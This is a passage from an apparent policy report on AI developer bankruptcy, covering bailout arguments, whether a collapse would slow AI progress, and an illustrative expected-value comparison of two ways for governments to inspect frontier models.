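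These links are the main argument for a government rescue. A rescue could prevent a chain of defaults, keep services running for customers who depend on them, and stop a hurried sale of dangerous models. The government could also attach safety conditions to its money.

The main argument against rescuing a failed AI developer is that investors who expect a rescue will take more risks and lend too cheaply, which makes a crash more likely. A rescue would also favour the failed developer over better-run rivals, and it could be expensive. The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors and lost about $11 billion of it.

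In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee borrowing for chips. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place."

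Sacks's argument is convincing if one company fails alone, but much weaker if a crash hurts all five. Defaults cluster in other industries, so such a crash is a serious possibility. Even then, a government could pay to keep the models secure and the service running for a few months while letting shareholders lose everything. That would avoid most of the damage without rewarding the people who took the risk.

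### Would a developer's collapse slow AI down?

Bankruptcies might leave more time to prepare for AI risks, as some people who worry about AI may hope, but that depends on whether one developer fails or the whole industry loses its funding.

Other companies can take over most of what an AI developer uses. The chips are often in cloud companies' data centres, and those companies can rent the chips to someone else. Researchers can move even faster. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to join Microsoft.

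Suppose developers together use 10 million chips and add 6 million a year. A developer with 2 million chips fails, and its rivals soon put 90% of those chips back into use. A year later the industry has 15.8 million chips instead of 16 million, a delay of about 12 days. If a funding crash instead cuts new orders to 2 million a year, the industry has 12 million chips after one year and reaches 16 million after three.

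These numbers are invented and leave out the knowledge that a team loses when it breaks up. If they are roughly right, an isolated failure would barely slow AI, while a crash could slow it considerably. A failure further up the supply chain might slow it more than either, because one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, according to Akimitsu.

A slowdown would not necessarily make AI safer. Safety researchers would lose jobs and computing power too, and the surviving developers might be the least careful ones. The failure of a single cautious developer could even do more harm than good if its chips and staff went to a reckless rival.

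### Choosing between two policies

Suppose a government can afford only one of two ways to inspect frontier models. It can pay for inspectors inside the two largest developers under agreements with those companies. Or it can pass a law that requires a less thorough inspection of any company running a frontier model, including one that bought the model in a bankruptcy. The table gives illustrative figures for how many of every 100 serious problems each policy would catch.

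| Industry structure in three years | Chance | Agreements with two companies | Law covering every operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | 50% | 60 | 45 |
| Five rivals of similar size | 41% | 30 | 40 |
| The leader fails and a buyer runs its models | 9% | 10 | 40 |
| **Expected number caught** | | **43.2** | **42.5** |

The agreements are slightly better on these odds, but they wouldn't be if the chance of failure rose above 12.5% and the chance of one dominant developer stayed at 50%. Halyard's combined risk of bankruptcy and forced sale was between 1% and 16%, depending on the assumptions, so a better forecast could change the government's choice.

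But it would not be worth much. If the true chance of failure were 16%, the government would catch 41.8 problems with the agreements instead of 42.5 with the law. Knowing for certain which structure would occur would be far more valuable, though no forecaster can offer that, because the government could then always pick the better policy and catch 50 problems on average.

Improving the law may be easier than improving the forecast. Suppose the government also gave its inspectors access to a dominant developer's unreleased models, and this raised the number of problems the law caught in the first row from 45 to 62. The law would then be the better policy under all three structures. It would catch 51 problems on average, more than the government could catch with the original policies and a perfect forecast. The government could choose the law without knowing which companies would survive, as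 long as catching the additional problems was worth more than the expense of the extra access.
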